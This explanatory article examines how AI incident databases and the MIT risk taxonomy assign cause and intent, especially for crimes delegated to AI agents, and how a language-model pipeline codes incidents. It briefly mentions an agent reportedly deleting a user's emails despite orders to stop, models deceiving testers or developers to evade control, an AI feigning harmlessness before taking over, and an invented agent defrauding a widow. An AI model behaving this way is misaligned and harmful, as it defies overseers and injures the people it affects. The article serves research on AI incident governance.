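# Classifying AI incidents by causal entity and intent

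## Incident databases, risk taxonomies and delegated harm

AI incident classification sorts recorded harms involving artificial intelligence by features such as who caused them, whether anyone intended them and what damage followed. Several organisations keep public collections of these records. Researchers use the number of records in each category as evidence of which AI risks are turning into real harm. Cause and intent are easy to assign when someone forges a photograph with an image generator or a driverless car hits a cyclist, but harder to assign when someone delegates an entire crime to software that plans the steps and carries them out.

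### Events and possible risks

In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) define an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system is implicated. Atherton is the lead editor and McGregor the executive director of the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public, edited collection of such events.

In that definition, "alleged" means that the editors record what their sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. A near harm is a chain of events that would easily have hurt someone if something outside the system had not stopped it. For example, it counts as a near harm if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard stopped it.

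"Implicated" sets a fairly low bar for causation. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to ask whether the specific harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If not, the system is implicated, even if it was neither the only cause nor the biggest one. Several parties can meet this test at once. A voice-cloning scam would not have happened without the scammer, for example, but that particular scam may well not have happened without the voice-cloning tool either. An event can therefore enter the database even if no one has settled what mainly caused it.

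Other bodies define AI incidents differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reported that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found there was still none a year later. The 2026 paper notes that the European Union's AI Act requires reporting of "serious incidents", which must involve realised harm such as a death or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, also covers some cases in which nobody has yet been hurt, such as when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls and this materially raises catastrophic risk. A count under the Californian rule would therefore include some worrying conduct by AI systems that a count under the European rule would miss.

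An incident also differs from a risk. Two years after the AIID opened, its review queue had filled with submissions about dangers that had not yet hurt anyone. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) attributed the backlog to their "eventy" definition of an incident, which requires the risk to have come true. They named the leftover cases "issues". For example, a paper showing that a type of model is open to a theoretical attack describes an issue, and there may be an incident once attackers use the weakness against a real target. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* similarly distinguishes incidents from "hazards", which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

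An entry in a catalogue of AI risks is more general still, since it need have no date, place or victim. It often includes a cause. For example, "criminals may use AI to produce scam messages" specifies a human cause and a bad intention. Someone classifying an actual incident has to work out the cause from press coverage, court filings or a company's own account, any of which may be thin or self-serving. Sidhu and colleagues note that researchers are applying categories made for possible risks to records of actual events, and list resolving this mismatch as an open problem.

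### Three linked resources

The AI Incident Database is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, an organisation set up to advance it, with substantial support from the Digital Safety Research Institute of UL Research Institutes. It opened to the public in November 2020. Each entry, called an "incident ID", is a short, neutral account of a single event or bounded episode, and editors attach the news stories and other documents that report it. Separate fields record the alleged developer of the AI system, the alleged deployer (whoever operated or used it, including attackers), the parties harmed and the systems involved. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to leave their own interpretation of intent out of the description.

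Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 148 new incident IDs for May to July 2026, which took the numbering to 1618. The AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page has since listed an incident numbered 1783. These numbers only roughly indicate how much harm has occurred. Incident 1486 is an investment-scam network spread over 15,500 web domains, while Incident 1566 is one man in Indore who lost about $2,000 to a cloned voice, and each counts as one incident. The count also depends on what the editors happen to look for. The summer batch has a cluster of cases from Kosovo because Atherton noticed some election deepfakes there and worked backwards through the local press. He warns against reading such clusters as measures of frequency, and the guide likewise describes the database as a selective record, not a census.

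The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* (the MIT AI Risk Repository from here on) is a catalogue of possible harms. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, extracted its 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. The catalogue is still growing, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine added frameworks and about 200 new risk categories in a single release. Each entry records a risk as an earlier author described it, with the source, a supporting quotation and a page number. The number of entries on a topic therefore reflects how often experts have written about it, which may have little to do with how often the harm occurs.

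The MIT researchers sort these entries with a domain taxonomy and a causal taxonomy. The domain taxonomy groups risks by kind into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Fraud and scams come under "Malicious Actors", while an AI system that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals comes under "AI System Safety, Failures, & Limitations". The causal taxonomy classifies how a risk comes about by entity (AI, human or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before or after deployment).

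The third resource, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, combines the other two. The team runs the reports behind AIID incidents through a language-model pipeline from Arcola AI, which classifies each incident under the MIT taxonomies and rates the severity of the harm. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, somewhat fewer than the AIID's numbering now implies. Its makers ask readers to treat the patterns as indicative, because the underlying reports are voluntary and uneven and because nobody has yet completed a systematic validation of the classifications and ratings.

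The AI Incident Tracker applies the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository to incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) at scale. The AIID also includes the MIT scheme in its *List of taxonomies*, alongside one taxonomy for types of harm and one for technical failures, and states that contributors are responsible for their own taxonomies. Its description of the MIT scheme gives 23 risk domains where MIT now has 24 subdomains, which suggests that the two projects are updated at different rates. Sidhu and colleagues report that none of the three taxonomies has been applied across the whole database, so the tracker is the natural place to look for an overall picture of cause and intent.

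### Agents and the people behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through tools, such as a web browser or an email account, toward a goal it has been given. Its principal is the person or group on whose behalf it acts. Companies use the word "agent" freely in marketing, and Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors to ignore the branding. To apply their tag for agent systems, editors need evidence that the system carried out a sequence of consequential steps through delegated tools, permissions or authority, such as the authority to delete files, send messages or initiate transactions.

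In a delegated operation, a principal sets the goal and an agent largely chooses and carries out the steps. Asking a chatbot to draft one scam letter does not qualify, because the person still picks the victim, sends the letter and handles the reply. The boundary is blurry, and many real cases will fall near it.

Misuse is harm that a person sought to cause with an AI system, whether or not the system malfunctioned. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a deepfake in a scam, which can be misuse even if the tool that made it worked as designed. They write that an incident can also be viewed as a system failure or a security breach, and that one event can be more than one of the three.

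Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does between points of human involvement. An agent that books flights for a week without supervision has more autonomy than one that asks before every click. Misuse concerns what the person wanted, which has no particular connection with how much the agent did on its own, so an operation can involve a great deal of both misuse and autonomy.

When a chart has one bar for harms caused by humans and another for harms caused by AI, readers tend to take the first as misuse and the second as autonomous action by AI. But people can also cause harm without intending to, as when a lawyer carelessly files citations that a chatbot invented. Delegating operations to AI complicates both readings.

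### An invented fraud

Suppose a fraudster gives an AI agent an email account, a payment link and one instruction: find people who can be persuaded to send money, and persuade them. He then goes away for the weekend. The agent searches death notices and picks a recently widowed woman. It writes to her posing as her late husband's pension fund and answers her doubts over eleven messages, until she pays $4,000. To make its story convincing, it also tries to get into her real pension account. Its repeated failed attempts cause the fund to freeze the account, and she goes two months without income. The fraudster finds the $4,000 on Monday but never learns that her pension was frozen.

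The fraudster and the agent both robbed this woman. The fraudster wanted strangers robbed, set the robbery going and kept the money. The agent also did it, in the ordinary sense that it chose her, invented the pension fund and wrote every lie she read.

The fraudster intended the theft but not the freezing of the pension, which brought him nothing and which he did not foresee. One could classify the intent behind each harm separately, but the AIID would most likely record the weekend as a single incident, with one description and one set of reports. It is also unclear whose intention should count, and whether an agent that pursues a goal intends anything. The classification depends on the exact wording of the intent axis.

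The AIID's own fields could record most of this case. An editor would list the fraudster as deployer, the company that built the agent as developer, the agent as an implicated system and the widow as the harmed party, without having to rank them. The causal codes are harder to assign because the tracker's model has to pick one value on each axis. "Human" and "Intentional" would group the case with ordinary deepfake scams. "AI" and "Intentional" would suggest that the agent itself meant to rob the widow, and "AI" and "Unintentional" would group the case with robotaxi collisions. A coder could defend any of these pairs from the same facts.

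Similar questions now arise with real incidents. In his roundup, Atherton puts 11 of the 148 new incidents in a group for agents, cybersecurity and "operational misuse". In one, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of an AI alignment director at Meta despite her commands to stop. The title of another refers to an "LLM-driven" ransomware operator, which could mean a person using a language model or something closer to the model itself. The group is small compared with the 27 incidents of scams and impersonation, but Atherton adds that several notable agent cases from late July arrived after his cutoff.

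### Why the totals matter

People outside the field already use these classifications. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) lists the 2026 World Disasters Report and Time magazine among those that have used the tracker's output to report on trends. The update also confirms that the models had to choose one category in each taxonomy, and raises the option of scoring how relevant every category is instead. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* mentions more technical uses for incident data in general, including spotting new risks, checking whether safety measures work and estimating risks for insurance policies.

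For most of those purposes, it matters a lot whether a harm was misuse, autonomous behaviour or both. If nearly all serious harm comes from people with bad aims, sensible remedies include checks on customers, faster removal of scam accounts, and prosecution. If agents are doing damage on their own initiative, the remedies lie more in limiting their permissions, requiring human approval for risky steps, and changing how developers train them. The widow's case calls for both kinds of remedy, but under a single label it would count as evidence for only one.

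Assigning a single label per axis could greatly misstate how much AI harm is misuse and how much is autonomous behaviour if delegated operations are common in the data, or are becoming common, and coders tend to resolve them the same way. One ambiguous fraud among 1,600 incidents would barely change these proportions.

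## How the entity and intent axes are defined

The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository is based on an eight-cell table in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015). That table classified the ways an AI system could become dangerous, and it had a clear place for a system that someone orders to commit a crime. The MIT team adapted the table to a different question, and such a system is much harder to classify in their version.

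### Yampolskiy's eight paths

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, classified the ways an AI system can become dangerous by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause. The three external causes are people making the system dangerous on purpose, people doing so by mistake, and the system's environment. The fourth cause is internal, which he defined as "self-modifications originating in the system itself". Combining the two stages with the four causes gives eight paths, which he lettered a to h.

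His examples of systems that are dangerous on purpose include military robots, malware, and software built to commit crimes while shielding its maker from legal responsibility. Mistakes include design errors before release and, after release, a misheard command or a user's badly thought-out order. The environment is the cause if a cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps a system friendly. A system becomes dangerous independently if, for example, it improves itself until it can remove its own safeguards, or pretends to be harmless for years while it waits to take over.

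Delegated crime belongs to path b, which covers systems made dangerous on purpose after deployment. Yampolskiy lists several ways to turn a safe system bad, including hacking it, feeding it lies, and giving it "orders to perform illegal or dangerous actions against others". He expected this to become much easier with off-the-shelf software that has a "just add goals" architecture, a fair description of today's AI agents.

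If an outside order made a system dangerous, this scheme classes the cause as external, however much the system does afterwards. An agent that follows such an order but picks its own victims has not modified itself, so the cause is still external. Yampolskiy admitted that most of the problems he listed could fit several categories, and he put each one where he thought it most likely to occur. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) restates his view that a self-aware machine that rebels is probably the least likely route to dangerous AI, and that an AI someone makes malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against.

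### What the MIT team changed

Slattery and colleagues needed a causal scheme for the risks they were extracting from other people's frameworks. They used best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers code a sample of their material with an existing framework, revise the categories to account for what does not fit, and repeat. They started from the 2016 workshop version of Yampolskiy's paper because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited, and defined its categories well enough to use. The categories settled after three rounds.

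To make the table usable for coding, the team first split Yampolskiy's "cause" into two variables, cause and intent. "On purpose" became external and intentional, "by mistake" became external and unintentional, "environment" became external with its own intent value, and "independently" became internal and unintentional. No path was both internal and intentional, so even the system that hides its aims for years would have counted as unintentional, presumably because no person meant it to happen.

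The final taxonomy has fewer values:

| | Yampolskiy | First MIT coding scheme | Final taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | External, internal | External, Internal, Both, Unclear | Human, AI, Other |
| Intent | On purpose, by mistake, environment (external causes only) | Intentional, Unintentional, Both, Environmental, Unclear | Intentional, Unintentional, Other |
| Timing | Before or after deployment | Pre-deployment, Post-deployment, Both, Unclear | Pre-deployment, Post-deployment, Other |

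Slattery and colleagues attribute their revisions as a whole to feedback from the coders and to risks that did not fit the earlier categories. Having one "Other" per axis also keeps the values mutually exclusive, a property they found many existing taxonomies lacked.

The team's example of "Both" as a source was an AI that someone programs to seek independence and that then starts improving itself. A delegated operation is similar, since a person starts it and a machine continues it. Coders no longer have a separate value for that combination.

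Replacing "external" and "internal" with "Human" and "AI" made a bigger difference. Yampolskiy classified dangers by where they originate, whereas the MIT taxonomy classifies risks by whose decision or action caused them. When an AI agent works on a criminal's orders, the agent's own decisions are irrelevant to Yampolskiy's classification, but a coder using the MIT taxonomy has to weigh them against the criminal's.

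### The levels and their examples

Slattery and colleagues define the levels as follows. The examples are theirs, slightly shortened.

| Axis | Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A decision or action by humans causes the risk | Choosing poor training data; malicious design; improper use of an AI system |
| Entity | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk | Generating harmful content; disempowering humans |
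| Entity | Other | The risk arises from human-AI interaction, or the cause is ambiguous or unspecified | A complex software toolchain that could threaten the language model built with it |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome from pursuing a goal | Someone programs an AI to deceive or to show bias |
| Intent | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal | An AI system develops biases because its training data were incomplete |
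| Intent | Other | The source does not clearly specify the intent | External tools that bring privacy problems to an application |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment | Coding errors leave vulnerabilities in a model |
| Timing | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment | People misuse an AI for harmful purposes |
| Timing | Other | The risk spans both phases, or its timing is unspecified | The electricity, cooling water and rare metals that generative models need |

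Timing is the easiest axis to apply to delegated operations because most of them happen after deployment. Yampolskiy did not define deployment, so the MIT team took it to mean that end users, not just developers, are using the product. An agent that a company is still testing in-house would therefore count as pre-deployment, even if it damaged someone else's computers.

### Coding what the source says

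In the full definition, the entity axis "captures which, if any, entity is presented as the main cause of the risk". The word "presented" matters because Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its original authors had described it and tried not to infer intentions that the text did not state. This rule is sensible for a catalogue of published opinion, since it stops the coders from changing what the experts said.

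But the rule also makes the code depend on how a sentence is worded, and for real incidents the wording is usually a journalist's. Under the rule, "Criminals will use AI agents to rob pensioners" has a human cause, while "AI agents will rob pensioners on behalf of criminals" has an AI cause, although both sentences describe the same robberies.

This ambiguity also arises without agents. The team's examples of a human cause include choosing poor training data, and their example of an unintentional outcome is an AI system that develops biases because its data were incomplete. These could easily be the same event, attributed to the engineer in one case and the model in the other. Most authors evidently attribute it to the model, since AI is the entity in 71% of the Repository's risks of unfair discrimination and humans are the entity in 13%.

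Other coders might resolve such cases differently. Three authors did the coding, with one person coding each risk and discussing it with the team where relevant. The team has not formally tested whether outsiders would classify new risks the same way.

### Whose action and whose goal

An operation that a person delegates to an AI agent fits the definitions of both Human and AI. The Human definition covers "improper use of AI systems", which includes sending an agent to steal. The AI definition covers "decisions or actions made by the AI system itself", such as choosing a victim and inventing a story to tell her.

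The definitions don't say how to rank causes, so the word "main" doesn't settle which code applies. The main cause is the principal if it means whoever started the operation, but the agent if it means whoever did most of the work. A test of whose absence would have prevented the harm often picks out both, as with the scammer and the voice-cloning tool. The main text of the 2026 paper omits "main" and refers only to risks "caused by a decision or action" of humans or of an AI system. The word still appears in the paper's supplement and in the copy of the definitions that the AI Incident Database displays.

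The intent axis has a similar gap. An intentional risk is an "expected outcome from pursuing a goal", but the definition doesn't specify whose goal. The first coding scheme was more explicit and had coders consider the intention of "the AI system, an external actor, or something else". Elsewhere in the 2026 paper, the goal belongs to "an entity", but this is not necessarily the entity on the entity axis.

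"AI" and "Intentional" together can therefore mean either that an AI system did something harmful that a person wanted done, or that the AI system was pursuing a harmful aim of its own. The codes don't distinguish these two situations, which are very different for someone worried about AI systems escaping human control.

The definition does not require the goal to be a person's. An AI agent can pursue a goal in the thin sense that it chooses steps it predicts will lead there, whether or not it has wishes. If its plan relies on a prediction that a widow will send money, her loss is an expected outcome. Counting only people's goals, on the grounds that software does not intend anything, would also exclude from the AI-and-Intentional combination every case in which a system acts against the wishes of everyone involved, and the Repository contains many of those.

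"Expected" is also broader than "wanted". Suppose the owners of a video platform foresee that their recommendation system will lead some teenagers to self-harm videos, but care only about viewing time. The harm is intentional on a literal reading, because it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but it is not misuse, because the owners did not seek it. A manager who tells an agent to clear a backlog "whatever it takes" may also expect some damage without seeking any.

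### Four combinations and one operation

The two axes give four combinations, excluding Other. Each has uncontroversial examples, but a delegated operation could fit any of the four, depending on whose conduct and which of its harms the coder considers.

| Codes | Plain example | How a delegated operation could land here |
|---|---|---|
| Human, Intentional | A man makes a fake nude image of a colleague to humiliate her | The coder focuses on the principal, who ordered the harm |
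| Human, Unintentional | A clinic relies on a general-purpose chatbot for drug doses and poisons a patient | The coder focuses on the principal, who failed to foresee what the order would lead to |
| AI, Intentional | A model deceives its testers so that they will not modify it | The coder focuses on the agent, whose steps were meant to produce the harm |
| AI, Unintentional | A driverless car fails to recognise a lorry and hits it | The coder focuses on the agent, whose steps had an effect that its plan did not predict |

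The hypothetical pension fraud can go in any row, because the theft is intentional, the freezing of the pension is unintentional, and a coder could name either the fraudster or the agent as the cause of each. A coder who thinks the fraudster mainly caused the freeze, because he let the agent act without limits, could choose "Human" and "Unintentional" for it. That would put part of a crime in the same row as the clinic's honest error.

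Coding the theft and the freeze separately would resolve the disagreement about intent, but coders would still have to choose between the fraudster and the agent as the causal entity.

### The two meanings of Other

Other seems the natural category for such cases, but how well it fits depends on which version of the definition a coder has. In the older wording, which the AI Incident Database still displays and the paper's supplement retains, the entity is Other if it "is not a human or AI or is ambiguous". The Repository's home page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, has a short equivalent. A coder using the older wording might reasonably reject Other for the pension fraud, because it has two clear causes, the fraudster and the agent, rather than an ambiguous one.

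The main text of the 2026 paper broadens the Other category to any risk that "arises from human-AI interaction rather than either agent alone". This fits a crime delegated to an AI agent well. A fraudster who gives the agent one instruction and then leaves it unsupervised hardly interacts with it, but the harm still comes from the two together. The coding procedure for risks also supports using Other, because the team chose it whenever a risk was relevant to several levels of an axis. Under the latest text, then, the best entity code for a delegated crime is arguably Other, although coders of actual incidents hardly ever use it.

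The "Other" category also holds every risk whose cause the source left vague. If it were used more often, a carefully documented case of an agent committing fraud for its principal would be counted with a passing remark about toolchains, and a reader of the totals could not tell them apart.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning causes to humans or to AI is a simplification, since many risks come from a combination of human decisions and system behaviour. They add that the taxonomies they reviewed rarely theorised such interactions explicitly. Coders who stay close to their sources can record only the interactions those sources describe.

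### How the catalogued risks divide

The team could place 1,480 of the 1,725 risks, or 86%, on the causal axes. Most of the others contained too little information or did not describe a risk. Among the coded risks, the two main entities are nearly equally common, and the two main intent values are tied.

| Axis | Shares of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, Human 38%, Other 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, Unintentional 35%, Other 30% |
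| Timing | Pre-deployment 13%, Post-deployment 62%, Other 25% |

The combinations of entity and intent are much less even. The published figures, summed across the three timings, put about 23% of the risks under Human and Intentional, about 20% under AI and Unintentional, and about 9% under Human and Unintentional. AI and Intentional accounts for 8% or slightly more, since the published table doesn't show values below 2%. Roughly two fifths of the risks have Other as the entity, the intent or both.

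Experts who write about AI risk mostly describe people doing harm on purpose or systems doing harm by accident, and the codes handle these two kinds of case best. Even here, the Human code is a poor measure of misuse. Risks with a human cause make up 38% of the total, but about 15 of those 38 percentage points are not coded Intentional. These risks include careless use, bad design decisions and cases where the source did not specify the intent.

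### The same choice among the domains

Several categories in the domain taxonomy imply who caused the harm, although sorting risks by the kind of harm doesn't require this. Slattery and colleagues accept that domains overlap but assign each risk to the single most relevant one, and a delegated operation could plausibly fit four.

The obvious one is domain 4, "Malicious actors & misuse". All three of its subdomain descriptions begin with "Using AI systems to", which takes a human user for granted. The entity is human in 72% of its risks of disinformation and surveillance, 76% of its risks of cyberattacks and weapons, and 81% of its risks of fraud. Of the fraud risks, 77% are both Human and Intentional, and the published table shows none at all that are AI and Intentional. Judging by precedent, the pension fraud would join the majority. (The paper numbers fraud 4.3 and cyberattacks 4.2, while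 the Repository's home page has them the other way round, so the number alone can mislead.)

Domain 4 also covers lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify and attack targets without human oversight. Here Slattery and colleagues come closest to a ruling on delegation. They treat most of the risks from these weapons as the result of purposeful decisions by the people who control them, even though the weapon picks the target. They make an exception for weapons that malfunction or escape control and do harm that their operators never intended, since that harm is not limited to misuse. By this reasoning, the theft in the pension fraud would be human misuse however much of the work the agent did, and the frozen pension would be a possible exception. However, Slattery and colleagues do not turn this reasoning about weapons into a general rule for the entity axis.

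Subdomain 5.2, "Loss of human agency and autonomy", is the only one that mentions delegation by name. It covers people who hand over key decisions to AI systems and end up disempowered or less able to think for themselves, as well as organisations that cede control to stay competitive. It is a poor fit for a criminal who delegates a fraud, because the criminal isn't harmed in this way and the victim delegated nothing. When the literature did discuss delegation, the MIT coders often chose neither humans nor AI as the entity. Half of the subdomain's risks are coded as Other, the highest share of any subdomain, with 26% coded as human and 24% as AI.

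The harder cases involve domain 7, on the safety and failures of AI systems. Subdomain 7.1 is titled "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which seems to exclude an agent that does what its user asked. But its description also covers systems that act in conflict with ethical standards, which includes an agent that swindles people at its user's request. Such an agent probably also acts against its developer's goals. A coder could include or exclude the case depending on whether they relied more on the title or the description.

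Subdomain 7.2 covers AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at hacking, that increase their potential to cause mass harm. Its description includes harm that comes about through malicious people, misaligned AI systems or plain failure, but 90% of its risks have AI as the entity and only 7% have humans. 67% are both AI and Intentional. By a rough calculation, subdomains 7.1 and 7.2 supply most of the Repository's AI-and-Intentional risks. A delegated crime coded as AI and Intentional would therefore share its codes with risks from systems that scheme against their makers.

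Because domain and entity are closely correlated, the domain taxonomy provides little independent check on the causal taxonomy. For example, if an AI agent breaks into hundreds of hospital networks on a gang's instructions, a coder could classify the incident as a cyberattack under domain 4, where 76% of the comparable risks have a human cause, or as a dangerous capability under 7.2, where 90% have an AI cause.

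## How an incident receives its codes

Editors at the AIID decide what counts as one event and who took part in it. A language model then reads the same sources and assigns the causal codes. The invented pension fraud can illustrate both stages if we suppose that a local newspaper covers it and a reader sends the article to the AIID.

### From a news story to an incident ID

The reader fills in a form with the article's web address, title, author, dates and full text. Atherton and McGregor call such an article a report, to distinguish it from the incident ID it supports. Editors remove adverts and menus but must not paraphrase or tidy the story, so the journalist's account of the fraudster and his agent enters the database word for word.

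An editor then searches the existing incidents for the same event, trying names, places and alternative spellings. If she finds nothing, she creates a new incident ID. She would probably date the incident to the agent's first email to the widow, because the guide lets editors date a scam from when someone uses deceptive material against a target, even if no money has changed hands. She uses "reportedly" or "allegedly" in the title where the facts depend on the source. Her description should be about 500 characters, or roughly 80 words, so it may mention the frozen pension only briefly.

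Editors normally add later sources about the same event to the same record. If the police charge the fraudster in spring and the pension fund publishes an account of the failed logins, the editor attaches both documents to the existing ID. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, or about four per incident. New sources can change the apparent cause. The newspaper might report that an AI agent robbed a widow, while the charge sheet describes a man who used software to commit fraud. A model that coded the incident in January would have been given different evidence from one that coded it in June.

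Deciding which reports describe the same event takes judgement. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pooled records from the AIID and two other collections and used a language model to group them. It prompted the model to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, because a missed merge only leaves a duplicate, while a wrong merge makes an incident disappear. Under a similar rule, AIID editors keep the report in unclear cases and ask for an editorial review instead of guessing.

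Deciding how many incidents a long operation contains is harder. Suppose the agent had robbed forty widows over the weekend. Atherton and McGregor allow editors to treat a coordinated campaign as one incident if it has the same actors, tools, targets and objective. They also allow a separate ID for a single robbery within the campaign if it is independently documented and useful to find on its own, but they warn against creating an ID for every target. The forty robberies might therefore become one incident or three, and any causal code attached to them would be counted that many times.

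*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal could count as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count harm spread across many people or deployments as an open problem.

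### The party fields

The editor also fills in four fields: alleged developer, alleged deployer, alleged harmed parties and implicated systems. All four fields use the same list of names and classes, so an entry's role depends on which field the editor puts it in.

If nobody has identified the fraudster, editors enter "scammers" rather than a placeholder such as "Unknown Actor". They record the widow as "elderly scam victims" because her name would not help readers understand the incident. They enter a company in the developer field only if a source identifies it. Atherton and McGregor warn against guessing OpenAI, Anthropic or Google just because their products are common. When a name is known, editors also enter a broader class so that researchers can find comparable cases.

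The agent is listed under implicated systems, along with other products and models. An agent that acted against everyone's wishes would also be listed there, with a person or organisation as its deployer if the sources supported naming one. The fields therefore don't establish the main cause of an incident or whether it was intentional.

Paeth and colleagues doubt that public sources are always enough to establish cause, and they think it is sometimes impossible to know what would have happened without the AI system. Their core editing method doesn't explicitly record this uncertainty, although taxonomies applied afterwards can. For example, an older taxonomy on the AIID marks each annotation as known or potential. The MIT causal codes have no such marker.

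### What the language model reads and returns

The older taxonomies covered only a fraction of the database. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with codes for harm and 188 with codes for technical failure, out of more than 750 in total in 2024. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) set out to process the whole collection with a language model. He built the tool for this during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and it became the basis of the AI Incident Tracker.

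Researchers had already tried language models on AIID material. The AI Incident Database's *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* describes an early tool that used Longformer, a model for long documents, to find existing incidents similar to a new text. In *Advancing AI Incidents Classification*, Chen, Do and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4's codes with manual ones on 17 incidents, using a different taxonomy of harms. GPT-4 sometimes produced categories that weren't in the taxonomy until they gave it step-by-step instructions, and its codes came closer to the manual ones when the prompt included worked examples.

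In the version Mylius described, the tool sent two requests per incident to the latest version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. In response to one, the model summarized the raw reports, identified the types of harm, and assigned the risk domain, subdomain and causal codes. In response to the other, it rated the severity of each harm using only structured information about the harms, because Mylius had found that commentary in the original reports contributed to misclassified severity.

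The causal codes were not protected in this way, because they came from the request that included the full reports. If a journalist's commentary can distort a severity rating, it can presumably also influence the choice between "Human" and "AI". This is more likely because the code is defined by which entity the source presents as the main cause.

The model has to return one value for each of entity, intent and timing because the MIT taxonomy's values are mutually exclusive, not because of a technical limit. As a result, the category counts on a chart add up to the number of incidents. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents drawn from news, allows several risk domains per incident but only one combination of entity, intent and timing. It also has no "Other" value, so the pension fraud would have to be coded as either human or AI, and as either intentional or unintentional.

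The tracker keeps some of the complexity that a single value removes. Mylius had the tool write a short justification for each classification and rate its confidence, based on whether the reports contained enough information. A June update to the AI Incident Tracker (2025) added a diagram of potential causes, a rating for autonomy, and fields for ambiguities and alternative interpretations. The pension fraud's record could therefore include the fact that the agent chose the victim and the lies, even if the chart showed the case only as "Human" and "Intentional".

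The codes appear in two places. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows codes for 988 incidents, with a notice that Mylius's work generated them automatically. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page gives the tracker's larger total of 1,600. Researchers should say which set they used, because the results differ. On the AIID's page, 42% of incidents are coded Intentional, compared with about half on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's charts page. Newer incidents, a newer model or both could explain the gap.

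Mylius acknowledged that the tool made mistakes. His spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human evaluator's. He gave no comparable estimate for the causal codes.

### The June 2026 validation study

The MIT AI Risk Initiative published a pilot study of the pipeline in June 2026. The researchers chose ten AIID incidents, one from each of the seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common (discrimination and toxicity, malicious actors, and AI system safety).

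Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the raw reports and classified each incident, using the same criteria and instructions as the pipeline. They were told to ignore anything they already knew about the case. Their agreement before discussion was the human baseline. They then discussed their differences and settled on consensus labels, which the researchers used to score the models.

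The eight models were Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time, and seven possible replacements. Three of these were also from Anthropic (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the cheaper Haiku 4.5) and two were from Google (Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview). The other two were Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.2. Each model classified the incidents under five taxonomies, covering harm severity, risk level under the EU AI Act, cause, domain and subdomain.

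The researchers measured agreement on the causal codes by exact match, the share of ratings on which two raters chose the same value. Each incident had three causal ratings, making 30 in all. They also used quadratic weighted kappa for severity and EU risk level, whose categories run from low to high. This measure corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

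The reviewers often disagreed with each other. Their weighted kappa was 0.31 for harm severity ("fair" on a common scale) and 0.56 for EU risk level ("moderate"). The models had the most trouble with EU risk level, where four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than expected by chance. Opus 4.6 then read the models' reasoning and proposed five clarifications to the prompt. With all five added, it matched or exceeded the human baseline on every taxonomy.

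With the original prompt, all eight models scored well above the human baseline on the causal codes. The researchers concluded that causal classification was the easiest of the five tasks.

Each model also classified the same incidents three times to test how often it repeated its answers. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94%, and Haiku 4.5 the least, at 69%. Both figures are averages over the five taxonomies, so they don't show how stable the causal codes are. Consistency also doesn't establish accuracy, because a model would be perfectly consistent on delegated crimes whether it always named the person or always named the agent as the cause.

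### How much of the agreement is cheap

The finding that causal coding is easy depends on a score that combines the separate questions of entity, intent and timing. Timing hardly varies, since 958 of the 988 incidents on the AIID's page are coded Post-deployment, so two raters can agree on almost every timing code without much thought. In a pilot of this size, raters who agree on all ten timing codes can disagree on six of the 20 entity and intent codes and still report 80% agreement overall. Their agreement on entity and intent would be only 70%.

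Exact match also gives full credit for agreement by chance. If two people assign timing codes at random, each choosing "Post-deployment" 97% of the time, both will choose it in about 94% of cases (0.97 × 0.97). The same calculation, adding up the chance of a match on each value, gives 58% for entity and 50% for intent. Averaged over the three axes, two people coding at random like this would agree about 67% of the time. Someone who coded every incident as AI, Unintentional and Post-deployment would match about 75% of the codes on the AIID's page.

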